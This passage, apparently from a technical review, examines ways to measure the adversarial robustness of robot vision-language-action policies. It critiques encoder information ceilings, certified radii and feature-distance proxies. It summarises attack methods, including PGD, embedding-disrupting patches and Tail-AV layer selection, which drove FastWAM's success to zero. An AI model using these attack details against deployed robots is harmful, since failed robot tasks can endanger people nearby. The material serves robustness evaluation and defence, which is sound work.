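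The radii come from 500 noisy copies of each observation at σ = 0.10. The last column gives the lowest success rate across 21 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including gradient attacks and random noise.

| Policy | Average certified radius | Clean success | Worst success when disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Attack training | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
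| Attack and radius training together | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Radius training afterwards | 0.183 | 59.2% | 8.3% |
| Attack training, then radius training afterwards | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |

The policy with the largest radius has the lowest success rate, both with and without disturbances. Across all five policies, the rank correlation between the radius and the worst success rate is −0.3. With 500 copies at this σ, the largest possible radius is about 0.22, so the policy with the largest radius must choose the same action in nearly every noisy copy at most states. This consistency doesn't make it competent, since a policy that ignored its observations and always moved left would get the maximum radius.

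Ranking by radius puts the three policies that can do the task in the right order, but a random ranking would also do so one time in six. The two best policies have nearly equal radii, 0.139 and 0.141, although their worst success rates differ by 18 points.

At a budget of 0.20 per value, a one-step gradient attack reduced the ordinary policy's success rate to 2.5%, but ten-step PGD left it at 72.5% even with five random restarts. A properly tuned ten-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the PGD attack was probably badly tuned, and the other policies may be more fragile than the table suggests.

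These radii apply to smoothed versions of the policies, and smoothing reduced clean success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the unsmoothed policies and uses the radius to compare training methods, "not as a deployment guarantee". The noise results for DeepThinkVLA and RD-VLA suggest that smoothing lowers success much more for some policies than for others. A developer can measure this drop with an ordinary noise test before collecting the thousands of samples that a certificate requires.

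## A five-minute check on the encoder

Passing noisy images through the encoder alone takes less computation than running the whole policy, and far less than running the task. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) proposes such a check for VLA models. It needs 200 random perturbations and about five minutes on one GPU, with no gradients, simulator or robot. The result is an amount of information, a quantity Tai derives from a theorem about how capable and robust a policy can be.

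### The theorem and its proof

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a variable is. If an expert moves the gripper left in half of all situations and right in the other half, the direction has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. The mutual information between a policy's direction and the expert's is 0.69 nats if the policy always moves the same way as the expert, and zero if it picks a direction at random.

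Let X be the clean image and X̃ = X + δ the attacked one. The expert's action is A*, and the policy's action is A on the clean image and Ã on the attacked one. The theorem is:

Cap + Rob ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

- Cap, the capability, is I(A*; A), the information that the policy's action gives about the expert's.
- Rob, the robustness, is I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), the information that the attacked action gives about the clean one, minus the information that the perturbation alone gives about it.
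- H(A*) is the entropy of the expert's actions.
- I(X; X̃) is how much the attacked image still reveals about the clean one.

An attacker chooses δ by looking at the image, so δ can itself contain information about the clean action. A policy that copied δ into its output would then seem to preserve information. Rob subtracts I(A; δ) to cancel this effect.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality: calculating something from a signal can't add information about the signal's source. It has three steps.

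1. Cap equals H(A*) minus whatever uncertainty about the expert's action remains once A is known. That remainder can't be negative, so Cap ≤ H(A*).
2. The policy calculates A from X, so I(A; X̃) ≤ I(X; X̃). It calculates Ã from X̃, so I(A; Ã) ≤ I(A; X̃). Together these give I(A; Ã) ≤ I(X; X̃).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A; δ) can only make Rob smaller.

Adding the three results gives the theorem. It holds for any attack, including one that adapts to the policy, but it requires a finite set of actions. OpenVLA meets this condition because it chooses each of its seven action numbers from 256 bins. For a policy with continuous actions, the tester must first sort the actions into bins. If the policy also starts from random noise, as π0 does, the proof requires separate noise for the clean and attacked actions, whereas a fair measurement of action shift uses the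 same noise for both.

The proof limits capability and robustness separately, Cap by H(A*) and Rob by I(X; X̃), so it doesn't support Tai's interpretation of the theorem as a trade-off between the two under a shared limit. A policy can reach both limits at once, as in Tai's own artificial example, where the correct action is the input itself and the policy copies its input. Real policies may well lose capability when they gain robustness, and Tai notes that adversarial fine-tuning typically lowers performance on clean tasks by 5–15%, but the theorem doesn't explain this loss.

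A high Rob also doesn't mean that the action stays the same. If an attack swaps the gripper's left and right moves, the gripper misses the can every time. Rob is still high because the attacked direction determines the clean one, so the two share the full 0.69 nats.

### From pixels to encoder features

For LIBERO images of 128 by 128 pixels, Tai estimates I(X; X̃) at about 3,900 nats for a perturbation budget of 8/255, even after allowing for the correlation between pixels. OpenVLA's capability is at most about 9 nats, so this limit is far too high to be useful. The limit is so high because most of the information in the pixels never affects the action.

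Tai therefore applies the same proof one stage later. If the policy sees the image only through an encoder φ, both actions depend on the encoder's features, and the data-processing inequality gives

Cap + Rob ≤ H(A*) + I(φ(X); φ(X̃))

The five-minute check estimates the last term, the encoder ceiling:

1. Draw 200 random perturbations within the budget and add them to stored task images.
2. Run the clean and perturbed images through the encoder.
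3. Find the principal components of the clean features, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and the variance μᵢ along each one.
4. Measure σ², the variance of the changes that the perturbations cause in the features.
5. Add up ½ ln(1 + μᵢ/σ²) over all the components.

The formula comes from communication theory, where it describes a set of channels with Gaussian noise. There, μᵢ is the strength of the signal in one channel and σ² is the strength of the noise. A component contributes a lot if its variation between images is large compared with the noise, and almost nothing if it is much smaller.

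On Spatial, the LIBERO suite that varies object layout, Tai reports σ² = 0.556 for OpenVLA at 8/255, so a component with μ = 4 contributes ½ ln(1 + 4/0.556) ≈ 1.05 nats to the ceiling. Compressing the attacked images with JPEG lowers σ² to 0.161 and raises that component's contribution to 1.63 nats. Over all components, the ceiling is 87.1 nats without compression and 155.6 with it. A higher ceiling means that the perturbations disturbed the features less, relative to how much the features normally vary.

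The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the slack. For Spatial at 8/255, it is

26.77 + 87.1 − 7.54 − 1.37 ≈ 105 nats

where the four numbers are H(A*), the encoder ceiling, Cap and Rob. Only the 87.1 comes from the encoder. Tai estimated the entropy and capability from 5,000 recorded frames with expert actions, and Rob requires an attack. Since those three terms change little from one budget to another, the slack mostly rises and falls with the encoder ceiling.

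Tai recommends three diagnostics based on this theory:

| Diagnostic | What it calculates | Perturbations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder ceiling | Slack, using the sum over components | Random | About 5 minutes |
| Defence comparison | Change in slack when a developer adds a defence | Random | About 5 minutes per defence |
| Comparison of architectures | Rob divided by Cap | PGD | About 15 minutes per setting |

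As Tai says, none of the three needs an attack on ground-truth labels, but for the third the tester still has to run PGD against the policy's own clean actions, with gradients through the whole network. The other two are noise-based checks.

### Random perturbations in the instructions, PGD in the results

The instructions for the check specify random perturbations, but according to an appendix to Tai's paper, the 87.1 nats came from a single batch of PGD perturbations. The published ceiling therefore doesn't show what a developer would get by following the instructions.

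Random perturbations could give a much higher ceiling than PGD for the same encoder and budget. If they moved OpenVLA's features only a tenth as far, σ² would be a hundred times smaller, and the component with μ = 4 would contribute 3.3 nats instead of 1.05. A developer can therefore compare two ceilings only if both come from the same kind of perturbation. Tai's experiments mainly test the ceiling computed with PGD.

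### Why the formula need not give an upper limit

Tai treats the sum over components as an upper limit on the information that survives an attack. This is correct if the noise is Gaussian and independent of the signal, because a Gaussian signal then carries more information than any other with the same variance. But PGD perturbations are neither Gaussian nor independent of the image.

If instead the signal is Gaussian and the noise may have any distribution, the formula gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the signal and what is received. This is because Gaussian noise leaves the least mutual information of all independent noise with a given covariance. *Worst additive noise* (2014) includes a short derivation.

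The component with μ = 4 shows how large the difference can be. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.556, 1.05 nats of information survive. If the noise instead shifts the feature by exactly 0.746, up or down with equal probability, its variance is still 0.556. But the shifted value then leaves only two possibilities for the original, so the surviving information is infinite if the feature is continuous.

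An attacker's perturbation also depends on the image, so it can partly cancel the signal and leave less information than the formula predicts. The sum over components is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper or lower limit.

Tai argues that the calculation limits how much information could survive any perturbation within the budget. But the attacker may also leave the image unchanged, which preserves all the information, so a finite value of this formula can't be an upper limit. A universal perturbation is a stronger counterexample because δ is the same for every image, and subtracting it recovers the clean image exactly unless some pixel values are clipped at black or white. All the information survives, yet universal perturbations did severe damage in Kalra and colleagues' tests.

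The estimate is also not a true upper limit, because two shortcuts omit some of what reaches OpenVLA's language model. The encoder has 2,176 features, but two hundred images yield at most 199 principal components, so the sum leaves out any others. Tai also pools the features over the whole image, while the language model receives separate features for each small region.

The theorem still holds, because it concerns the true mutual information, but all these objections affect the estimate that a tester calculates and compares with other estimates.

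As a separate check, Tai used a contrastive estimator, which gives a lower bound, and found that at least 4.6 nats survive in the encoder on Spatial at 8/255. The estimator can't return more than 4.85 nats with the batch size used, so the true value could be far higher.

### A limit that no policy could reach

Tai reports no violations of the theorem in 308 test cases:

- 252 artificial cases with Gaussian variables, for which every term has an exact formula;
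- 48 cases with OpenVLA and PGD, covering four LIBERO suites, four budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and three random seeds;
- 4 cases with Square Attack, which needs no gradients;
- 4 cases with sequences of ten steps, taken from recorded demonstrations.

The inequality is proven, so the tests were bound to find no violations if the estimates were roughly correct. The tests therefore check the estimators more than the theorem. The OpenVLA tests were also very easy to pass, because the main one used the pixel version of the limit, which is in the thousands of nats.

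The encoder ceiling is much lower but still too high to constrain Cap and Rob, which together never exceed 10.6 nats. The ceiling ranges from 39 to 227 nats across suites and budgets, and the entropy of the expert's actions adds roughly another 25.

No policy with OpenVLA's action format could have reached the encoder ceiling in any of these cases. Each action is seven numbers with 256 bins each, so its entropy is at most 7 × ln 256 ≈ 38.8 nats. The information an action shares with anything else can't exceed that entropy, so Rob can't exceed 38.8 nats even for a perfectly robust policy. The lowest ceiling is already above that, so knowing the ceiling doesn't narrow the range of how robust the policy might be.

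The encoder ceiling could still be a useful proxy if it tended to be higher or lower for fragile policies. The theorem neither predicts nor rules out such an empirical relationship.

### Attacked task runs

Tai ran complete tasks with OpenVLA under ten-step PGD. On Spatial, the results for four budgets were:

| Budget | Encoder ceiling (nats) | Slack (nats) | Rob (nats) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
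| 2/255 | 188.5 | 206 | 1.26 | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 134.3 | 152 | 1.35 | 4 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 87.1 | 105 | 1.37 | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 58.3 | 76 | 1.46 | 0 of 6 |

Tai reports a correlation of 0.96 between the slack and the success rate, but both fall because the attacker's budget grows. Any quantity that shrinks steadily as the budget grows would correlate with success here, including the negative of the budget. A developer already knows that a larger budget is more dangerous and needs to know how policies differ at the same budget.

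Six runs per budget also leave a lot of uncertainty. A policy with a true success rate of 39% would fail all six runs about one time in twenty.

Rob is meant to measure robustness directly, but it does not detect the policy's collapse, rising slightly while the success rate falls from 83% to zero. Averaged over all four suites, Rob is 1.24, 1.31, 1.30 and 1.30 nats at the four budgets. Tai also cites a result that OpenVLA's success falls from above 95% to under 5% under PGD at 16/255, and attributes it to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024). But the attacks in that paper use adversarial patches, which have no such pixel budget, so Tai's own runs are better evidence for the collapse.

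Part of the explanation may be that Rob is hard to estimate. Tai obtained the values above by sorting each action number into 16 bins and counting how often each pair of clean and attacked bins occurred in 200 images. There are 256 possible pairs but only 200 images, so coincidences can look like a real relationship. A standard correction removes some of this error, but perhaps not all.

Tai also used MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. It gave negative values for all 48 OpenVLA cases, although mutual information can't be negative. With 2,000 images instead of 200, MINE gave −0.13 nats for Spatial at 8/255 and a nearest-neighbour method gave about −0.8. Tai concludes that the true value is near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the binned estimate of 1.37 nats. In one group of artificial cases, MINE's estimate of Rob rose from 0.53 to 1.12 nats as the noise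 grew tenfold, although adding independent noise can only lower the true value.

Simply measuring the action shift worked somewhat better. The average distance between clean and attacked actions grew from 0.72 at an attack budget of 2/255 to 0.92 at 16/255. The increase is modest for an eightfold larger budget, but it is in the right direction.

### A correlation with the wrong sign

Tai also compared results with and without an attack at 8/255 on all four suites, again with six runs each. Each suite had its own fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

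| Suite | Published slack without attack | Slack at 8/255 | Success without attack | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.9 | 105.0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Object | 17.0 | 77.9 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Goal | 16.1 | 96.1 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Long tasks | 22.6 | 138.1 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Here, higher slack goes with lower success, the opposite of the pattern across budgets. Tai reports a correlation of −0.84 (Spearman's ρ = −0.74) and concludes that slack separates safe conditions from compromised ones.

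The negative correlation comes from how Tai calculated the slack for the unattacked conditions. The published value for Spatial, 26.77 − 7.54 − 1.37 ≈ 17.9, omits the encoder ceiling and subtracts the Rob measured at 8/255. With no perturbation, σ² is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ceiling. Ranking the four unattacked conditions above the attacked ones, as the formula implies, changes Spearman's ρ from −0.74 to +0.83.

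The corrected correlation is no better evidence for the check, because it mostly reflects whether an attack took place. Among the four attacked conditions, ρ is exactly zero. The policy failed every run on only two suites, the ones with the highest and lowest slack.

These are also the only attacked task runs in Tai's paper. Nobody has yet calculated the ceiling for several policies on the same tasks and compared it with their success under the same attack, so the check's accuracy at ranking policies hasn't been measured. Two policies with identical encoders get identical ceilings when tested with the same images and the same random perturbations, even if one has a much more fragile action head.

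The ratio of Rob to Cap can distinguish such policies because it depends on the actions. Tai calculated both terms for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy with 500 million parameters, but defined Cap as the entropy of the policy's own clean actions rather than its agreement with an expert. On Spatial at 8/255, dividing the published values gives 0.18 for OpenVLA and 0.10 for each of the other two. These ratios would make OpenVLA the most robust, but OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA have higher Cap because their continuous actions spread over more bins, and Tai says this difference doesn't reflect policy quality.

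The ratio also depends on the number of bins, and the published values use 256 for Cap and 16 for Rob. Tai found Rob no larger than Cap in all 144 cases, but these definitions guarantee this, since a variable can't share more information with another variable than its own entropy.

### Comparing defences

Tai measured how several defences change the encoder ceiling. Three of them alter the image before it reaches the encoder: JPEG compression at quality 50, a blur with a width of one pixel, and a reduction of each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. The results for the Goal suite, from one random seed, were:

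| Budget | Ceiling without defence (nats) | Change with JPEG | Change with blur | Change with 3-bit colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 181.9 | +81.7 | −28.0 | −53.1 |
| 4/255 | 126.4 | +98.2 | +9.8 | −7.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | +69.6 | +28.8 | +8.5 |
| 16/255 | 54.0 | +37.1 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

JPEG raises the ceiling most, followed by blur and then 3-bit colour. Tai found this order in 11 of 12 combinations of suite and budget, and calculated that the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 30 million. That calculation treats the combinations as independent, although they share one encoder and the same three filters. More importantly, the order describes how much each filter quiets the features, and no task runs show whether the filters protect the policy in the same order.

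The fourth defence was adversarial training of the language model. Tai added small trainable matrices to the model's last four layers, trained them for 5,000 steps on images attacked with three-step PGD, and left the encoder unchanged. On Spatial, this changed the ceiling by 6% at 2/255 and by 0.7% at 8/255. Rob changed much more, rising by 0.93 nats at 2/255 and falling by 0.36 at 8/255, according to MINE estimates in an earlier version of the paper. Those estimates are unreliable, but one could hardly have detected any effect of this training, good or bad, from the ceiling.

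Tai warns against ranking defences by slack alone, because a defence can improve Rob and enlarge the slack at the same time. Tai's example is JPEG at 2/255, where the slack grows by 89 nats and, according to the text, Rob improves by 0.4. But the table of binned estimates shows a gain in Rob of only 0.10. The 0.4 gain matches the earlier MINE estimates, which are −0.93 without compression and −0.53 with it. The binned estimates for undefended OpenVLA typically vary by 0.05 to 0.15 between seeds, so a gain of 0.10 may be noise.

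The ceiling can also rise even when a defence fails. In Jiang's defended policy, the original patch moved the encoder's features only 15–28% as far as before. If the clean features still varied as much, σ² would fall to 2–8% of its former value and the ceiling would rise sharply, even though the tuned attack still defeated the policy.

### Finding where a defence acts

Tai's more defensible use for the check is to find which part of a policy a defence affects. A large change in the ceiling means the defence has altered the encoder or the images entering it, as JPEG does. Tai adds that adversarial training of the language model never changed the ceiling by more than 8.7%, which separates it well from the image filters.

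The figures support only the first half of this. On the Object and Goal suites, image filters also changed the ceiling by 8.7% or less in 6 of 24 measurements. On Object at 16/255, 3-bit colour changed it by 1.4 nats out of 39.6, or less than 4%. A small change could therefore come from either a filter or the language model.

Random perturbations should make the distinction clearer than PGD. Adversarial training didn't change the encoder, so the ceiling presumably changed slightly because PGD found different perturbations for the retrained policy. If a tester uses the same images and the same random perturbations before and after applying a defence, a defence that changes neither the encoder nor its inputs can't change the ceiling. Any difference beyond rounding error then means that the features have changed.

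A developer who built the defence usually knows this already. The check is more useful for a model from another supplier, or after fine-tuning that was supposed to leave the encoder frozen. It can also help plan an attack. If the ceiling jumps when the developer switches on an image filter, the evaluator should optimise the attack again with the filter in place.

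## From changed features to changed actions to failed tasks

An altered camera image makes a task fail in three steps. The encoder turns the image into different features, the rest of the policy turns those features into a different action, and the actions that follow take the robot into a state it can't recover from. A measurement at any of these steps could serve as a proxy. The encoder ceiling is a measurement at the first step.

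### Measuring how far features move

Let h(x) be the features of a clean image and h(x + δ) the features of the altered one. The most direct measure is normalised displacement:

d = mean ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ / median ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖

The numerator of d is the average distance an attack moves an image's features, and the denominator is the typical distance between the features of two clean images. If an attack moves the can policy's features by 3 on average and the features of two clean images are typically 30 apart, d is 0.1. Without the division, a network whose features were all ten times larger would look ten times more fragile.

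Nearest-neighbour recovery is the share of altered images whose clean version is among the k clean images with the closest features. It doesn't depend on the scale of the features.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the group of clean features with the group of altered features. It uses a similarity score, often exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD² is the average similarity within the clean group, plus the average similarity within the altered group, minus twice the average similarity between the two. It is zero when the groups coincide. But MMD does not account for which altered image came from which clean one. If an attack gave every image of a can on the left the features of a can on the right, and vice versa, MMD could be close to zero while the robot reached the wrong way every time. Displacement and recovery would both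 detect the swap.

### Opposite rankings from unequal tests

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) calculated all three measures for 48 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Three learned from clean images only. The other 45 learned from attacked images, one for each combination of three kinds of attack, five budgets and three random seeds.

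All three attacks take a single gradient step and differ only in how they scale it. The sign attack changes every pixel value that has a nonzero gradient by ε. The Euclidean attack scales the gradient to a fixed length. The peak attack scales it so that only the most sensitive pixel value changes by the full ε and the others change by less. Ismalej and colleagues call the peak attack the ℓ∞ attack, but it is much weaker than the sign attack, which has the same limit per pixel.

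The table shows the results at a budget of 16/255, with a separate budget of 1.0 for the Euclidean attack.

| Network trained on | Accuracy lost to its own attack | Accuracy under sign attack | Accuracy under Euclidean attack | Accuracy under peak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign attack | 18.6 points | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| Euclidean attack | 22.0 points | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| Peak attack | 8.9 points | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |
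| Clean images | – | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |

The peak-trained network loses the least accuracy under the attack it was trained on, but it ranks last among the defended networks on the feature measures. Its average displacement over the three attacks is 0.153, the largest among the defended networks, and only 55% of its altered images have their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and feature geometry can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

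The reversal comes mostly from testing the networks on attacks of unequal difficulty. Measured by Euclidean length, the peak attack moved the image only about a quarter as far as the sign attack, and even the undefended network lost only 12.7 points to it. In each of the last three columns, every network faces the same attack, and the peak-trained network comes last among the defended ones, which agrees with the geometry. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge this too. Their result is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures from mismatched attacks, but it isn't strong evidence that features contain information about robustness that accuracy doesn't.

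Displacement also doesn't indicate how much accuracy a network will lose. Under the sign attack at 32/255, training on the peak attack reduced displacement from 0.414 to 0.300, more than half of the reduction that training on the sign attack achieved. But it reduced the accuracy loss only from 85.6 to 72.1 points, while training on the sign attack reduced it to 32.6 points.

A more serious problem for proxy use is that feature scores can stay good while accuracy falls. The figures above come from a three-dimensional embedding, a compressed map of the features that links each altered image to its clean version. In the undefended network's original 64-dimensional features, a sign attack at 4/255 left recovery at 100%, and a statistical test based on MMD found no difference between the clean and altered groups, but accuracy dropped from 89.3% to 80.6%. At 16/255, recovery was still about 87%,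 while accuracy had fallen to 29.6%. Good feature scores therefore don't show that a network is robust, because an attack only has to move the features a short way in the direction that changes the answer.

These were very small networks, trained on 1,000 images and tested with single-step attacks. They classified digits and didn't control anything. Calculating the distances and neighbour counts for the whole experiment took less than a minute, but it required attacked images and therefore gradients.

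### Do feature changes cause the failures?

Attacks that target only the features provide more direct evidence from robots. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh et al., 2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). The attacker needs the encoders' weights but not those of the language model or the action head. The attacker optimises the patch to push the features of each image region away from their clean values and to change how closely they match the features of the words in the instruction.

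The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area. For the two models with a wrist camera, each view has its own patch. The following success rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Clean images | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Changing the features is therefore enough to make OpenVLA fail every task, even if the attacker doesn't check which actions result. Under the same attack, π0 still succeeds in more than half of its runs. But Tae and Lee's patch, which targets the velocity field in the action head, makes π0 fail almost every task, so an evaluator who attacked only the encoder would miss most of that weakness.

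Xu and colleagues also tested whether keeping the features stable prevents failures. They retrained only OpenVLA's encoder, so that patched images give nearly the same features as clean ones. Success rose from zero to 34% under EDPA, and from about 3% to 22% and 39% under two patches that an earlier study had designed to change the actions directly. Stabilising the features therefore helped even against attacks whose objectives don't include features. However, these gains may be overestimates, because a tuned attack removed most of the benefit of Jiang's similar defence.

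Some of the best evidence on whether the size of a feature change predicts the damage comes incidentally from a study of attack detection. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested several detectors on π0, including one that flags an image when its features lie far from those of clean images. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an attacked image gets a higher score than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

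Besides EDPA, the tests included VLA-Hijack, a patch that suppresses the features of the robot arm, and UPA-RFAS, which disrupts features and attention together. A fourth change added a natural-looking second robot arm to the picture. The researchers optimised the patches on one of the four LIBERO suites and applied them to all four.

| Change to the image | Detection by feature distance (AUROC) | π0's average success |
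|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% |
| EDPA patch | 1.000 | 82% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0.998 | 76% |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 1.000 | 21% |
| Second robot arm | 0.713 | 45% |

The detector identified the EDPA patch perfectly on every suite, although the patch had no measurable effect on success on two of them. The second arm was much harder to detect and reduced success far more. AUROC doesn't measure how far the features move, and once it reaches 1 it can't distinguish a large shift from an even larger one. Still, these results don't fit the idea that images with stranger features are more dangerous.

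A second robot arm presumably works because it changes something the policy relies on. Wang and colleagues noticed that transferable patches tend to disturb the model's representation of the robot. Some produce arm-like features where the patch is, and others suppress the real arm's features. EDPA's patches even look somewhat like robot arms to a person. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image from a fixed camera.

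To test this idea, Wang and colleagues modified a patch attack on OpenVLA. They still optimised the patch to change the actions, but added a penalty for moving the features in the robot's part of the image away from their clean values. The attack worked as before when the penalty was small, but its success rate fell to about that of a random-noise patch when the penalty was large.

This supports a causal role for the robot's features, but the experiment lacks an important control, which is a penalty that preserves an equally large part of the background. Any strong penalty restricts the optimiser, so that one might have weakened the attack in the same way. The test also covers only one model, one attack and one LIBERO suite. Wang and colleagues note that an attack on a particular task could change how the model represents an object without changing how it represents the robot. For the can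 policy, shifting the perceived position of the can would be enough to cause failure. A feature test limited to the robot arm might be more informative than one that averages over the whole image, but it would miss such an attack.

### How strongly the action responds

A tester can include the whole policy in the measurement by estimating its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the action per unit of change in the input. CLEVER does this for a classifier's margin. Sampling random inputs gives only a lower bound on the constant, because the sample almost certainly misses the worst pair of inputs.

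In *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), the estimate serves a different purpose. The study asks why flow-matching policies sometimes outperform policies that predict an action by ordinary regression, and one hypothesis was that they can respond more sharply to small changes in the scene. To test it, Pan and colleagues avoided altering the images directly, since many altered images show scenes that can't occur. They moved the robot instead:

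1. Choose 100 states in which the demonstrations are most ambiguous about what to do.
2. In each state, add a little Gaussian noise to the expert's action, 64 separate times.
3. Carry out each noisy action in the simulator and record the new observation.
4. Compare the policy's next action with the one it gives after the noise-free action, and keep the largest ratio of action change to injected noise.
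5. Average the results over the 100 states.

The tasks were Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target; Kitchen, in which it completes several household steps in any order; and Tool-Hang, which requires a precise insertion. Some policies received camera images, and others received object positions as numbers.

| Task and input | Regression policy | Flow-matching policy |
|---|---|---|
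| Push-T, object positions | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, object positions | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, object positions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

The flow-matching policies were less sensitive in every case, so greater sharpness can't explain their advantage. But the table isn't a robustness ranking, because the procedure covers only changes that a slightly different movement could cause, such as a gripper that is a few millimetres off course, and not adversarial patterns of pixel values. Diffusion policies are close relatives of flow-matching ones, and the attack by Kalra and colleagues cut a diffusion policy's success rate on the can task from 97% to zero.

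The values are also hard to compare between tasks, because the published formula divides by the size of the action noise and not by the resulting change in the observation. A task in which small movements change the scene a lot therefore gets a higher value. This matters less when comparing two policies in the same states, but even then a high value isn't necessarily a fault. Flow-matching policies had an average success rate of 96–97% on Kitchen, where they need to switch abruptly between household steps, but only 54–75% on Tool-Hang, where the estimate is almost nine times lower.

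### Which internal changes reach the action head

A measurement between the encoder and the final action can also track which of the changes the policy uses. *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for FastWAM, a world-action model whose action head reads visual information from 30 layers through attention.

In an attention layer, the action head sends out queries, and each region of the image supplies a key and a value. How well a query q matches a region's key determines the weight a that the region receives. The action head then reads the weighted sum of the values, y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … For small changes δk in the keys and δv in the values, what it reads changes by approximately

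Σ aⱼ δvⱼ + (1/√m) Σ aⱼ (q · δkⱼ)(vⱼ − y)

where m is the length of a key. A large change can therefore be harmless. If a value moves by 10 in a region with a weight of 0.001, the output moves by 0.01. If another moves by only 1 but has a weight of 0.3, the output moves by 0.3, which is 30 times as much. The two sums can also cancel. A patch trained to shift only the keys of one FastWAM layer reduced success to zero, but a patch trained to shift both the keys and the values of the same layer left it at 91.5%.

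Wu and colleagues turned this into a score called Tail-AV. For each layer, they optimise a small patch for 100 steps to displace that layer's keys and values. They then multiply attention weight by value size, a‖v‖, for every query and region, and average the largest 0.5% of these products. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between this average with the patch and without it, taken over ten stored observations, one per task. If the patch raises the average from 2 to 3 on one task, that task adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Calculating the score requires the policy's weights and gradients, but doesn't require running any tasks.

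The short tests use 3,000 optimisation steps across all 30 layers, while training a full 10,000-step patch against every layer would take 300,000. After scoring the layers, Wu and colleagues discard the short-test patches and train a new one against the three to five layers with the highest scores.

To check the choice of layers, they changed only which three layers the attack targeted. They repeated the final training three times and did 200 task runs for each patch.

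| How the three layers were chosen | Average success under attack | Range over three trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Tail-AV | 1.5% | 1.5% each time |
| Evenly spaced | 22.2% | 18.5–26.5% |
| Largest displacement in the short test | 46.3% | 44.5–47.5% |
| Random set 1 | 85.3% | 84.5–86.5% |
| Random set 2 | 44.8% | 5.5–65.5% |
| Random set 3 | 15.7% | 9.5–25.0% |

Choosing the layers whose features moved furthest was no better than choosing them evenly or, on this small sample, at random. An evaluator who used that rule would report a success rate of nearly 50% for FastWAM, although a patch of the same size can reduce it to almost zero. A single attack run can also be misleading, since reshuffling the training images alone changed the result for random set 2 from 65.5% to 5.5%.

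Tail-AV is less useful for ranking all 30 layers. Its rank correlation with the strength of a full attack on each layer is 0.52, compared with 0.53 for plain displacement of the values, 0.51 for the attention weights alone, and 0.32 for displacement of the keys. Its advantage is in identifying the most vulnerable layers. Its three highest-scoring layers were all among the nine that failed earliest under full attacks, which would happen about one time in 48 with three random layers. That is enough for choosing where to attack, but Wu and colleagues warn against treating the score as a calibrated measure of the final damage.

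The same method cut FastWAM's success rate from 92.4% to zero but had little effect on two other models. Its strongest patches lowered the success rate of LingBot-VA, which predicts future images before it acts, only from 92.4% to 87.2%. They lowered that of Cosmos Policy, which generates images and actions together, from 96.8% to 89.2%. Six existing attacks were no more effective against either model.

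Other results from the same study suggest that these two models seem robust because the attack doesn't suit them. LingBot-VA stores information from earlier images. When Wu and colleagues optimised a patch through that stored history, success fell from 94% to 82%, although most of the extra failures occurred on one task. For Cosmos Policy, putting the patch in both camera views instead of the main view alone raised the action shift from 0.33 to 0.65. The Tail-AV score helps an evaluator attack a given model, but none of the comparisons tests whether it is higher for fragile models than for robust ones.

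In LingBot-VA, features and actions also responded differently to a longer stored history. As the history grew from 1 to 2 planning rounds, the relative displacement of the keys and values fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35, but the action shift nearly quadrupled, from 0.26 to 1.04. At 15 rounds, displacement was down to 0.32 and the action shift was 0.68. A tester who measured only the features would have expected the patch to become steadily less harmful.

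The choice of layers doesn't carry over between versions of a model either. On a FastWAM policy trained separately for a physical Piper arm, the three highest-scoring layers were 4, 27 and 0, whereas in simulation they were 29, 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure and digitally inserted the patch for the top five layers into the head camera's image. The robot then failed all ten attempts at each of the three tasks it could do without the patch.

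### From a shifted action to a failed run

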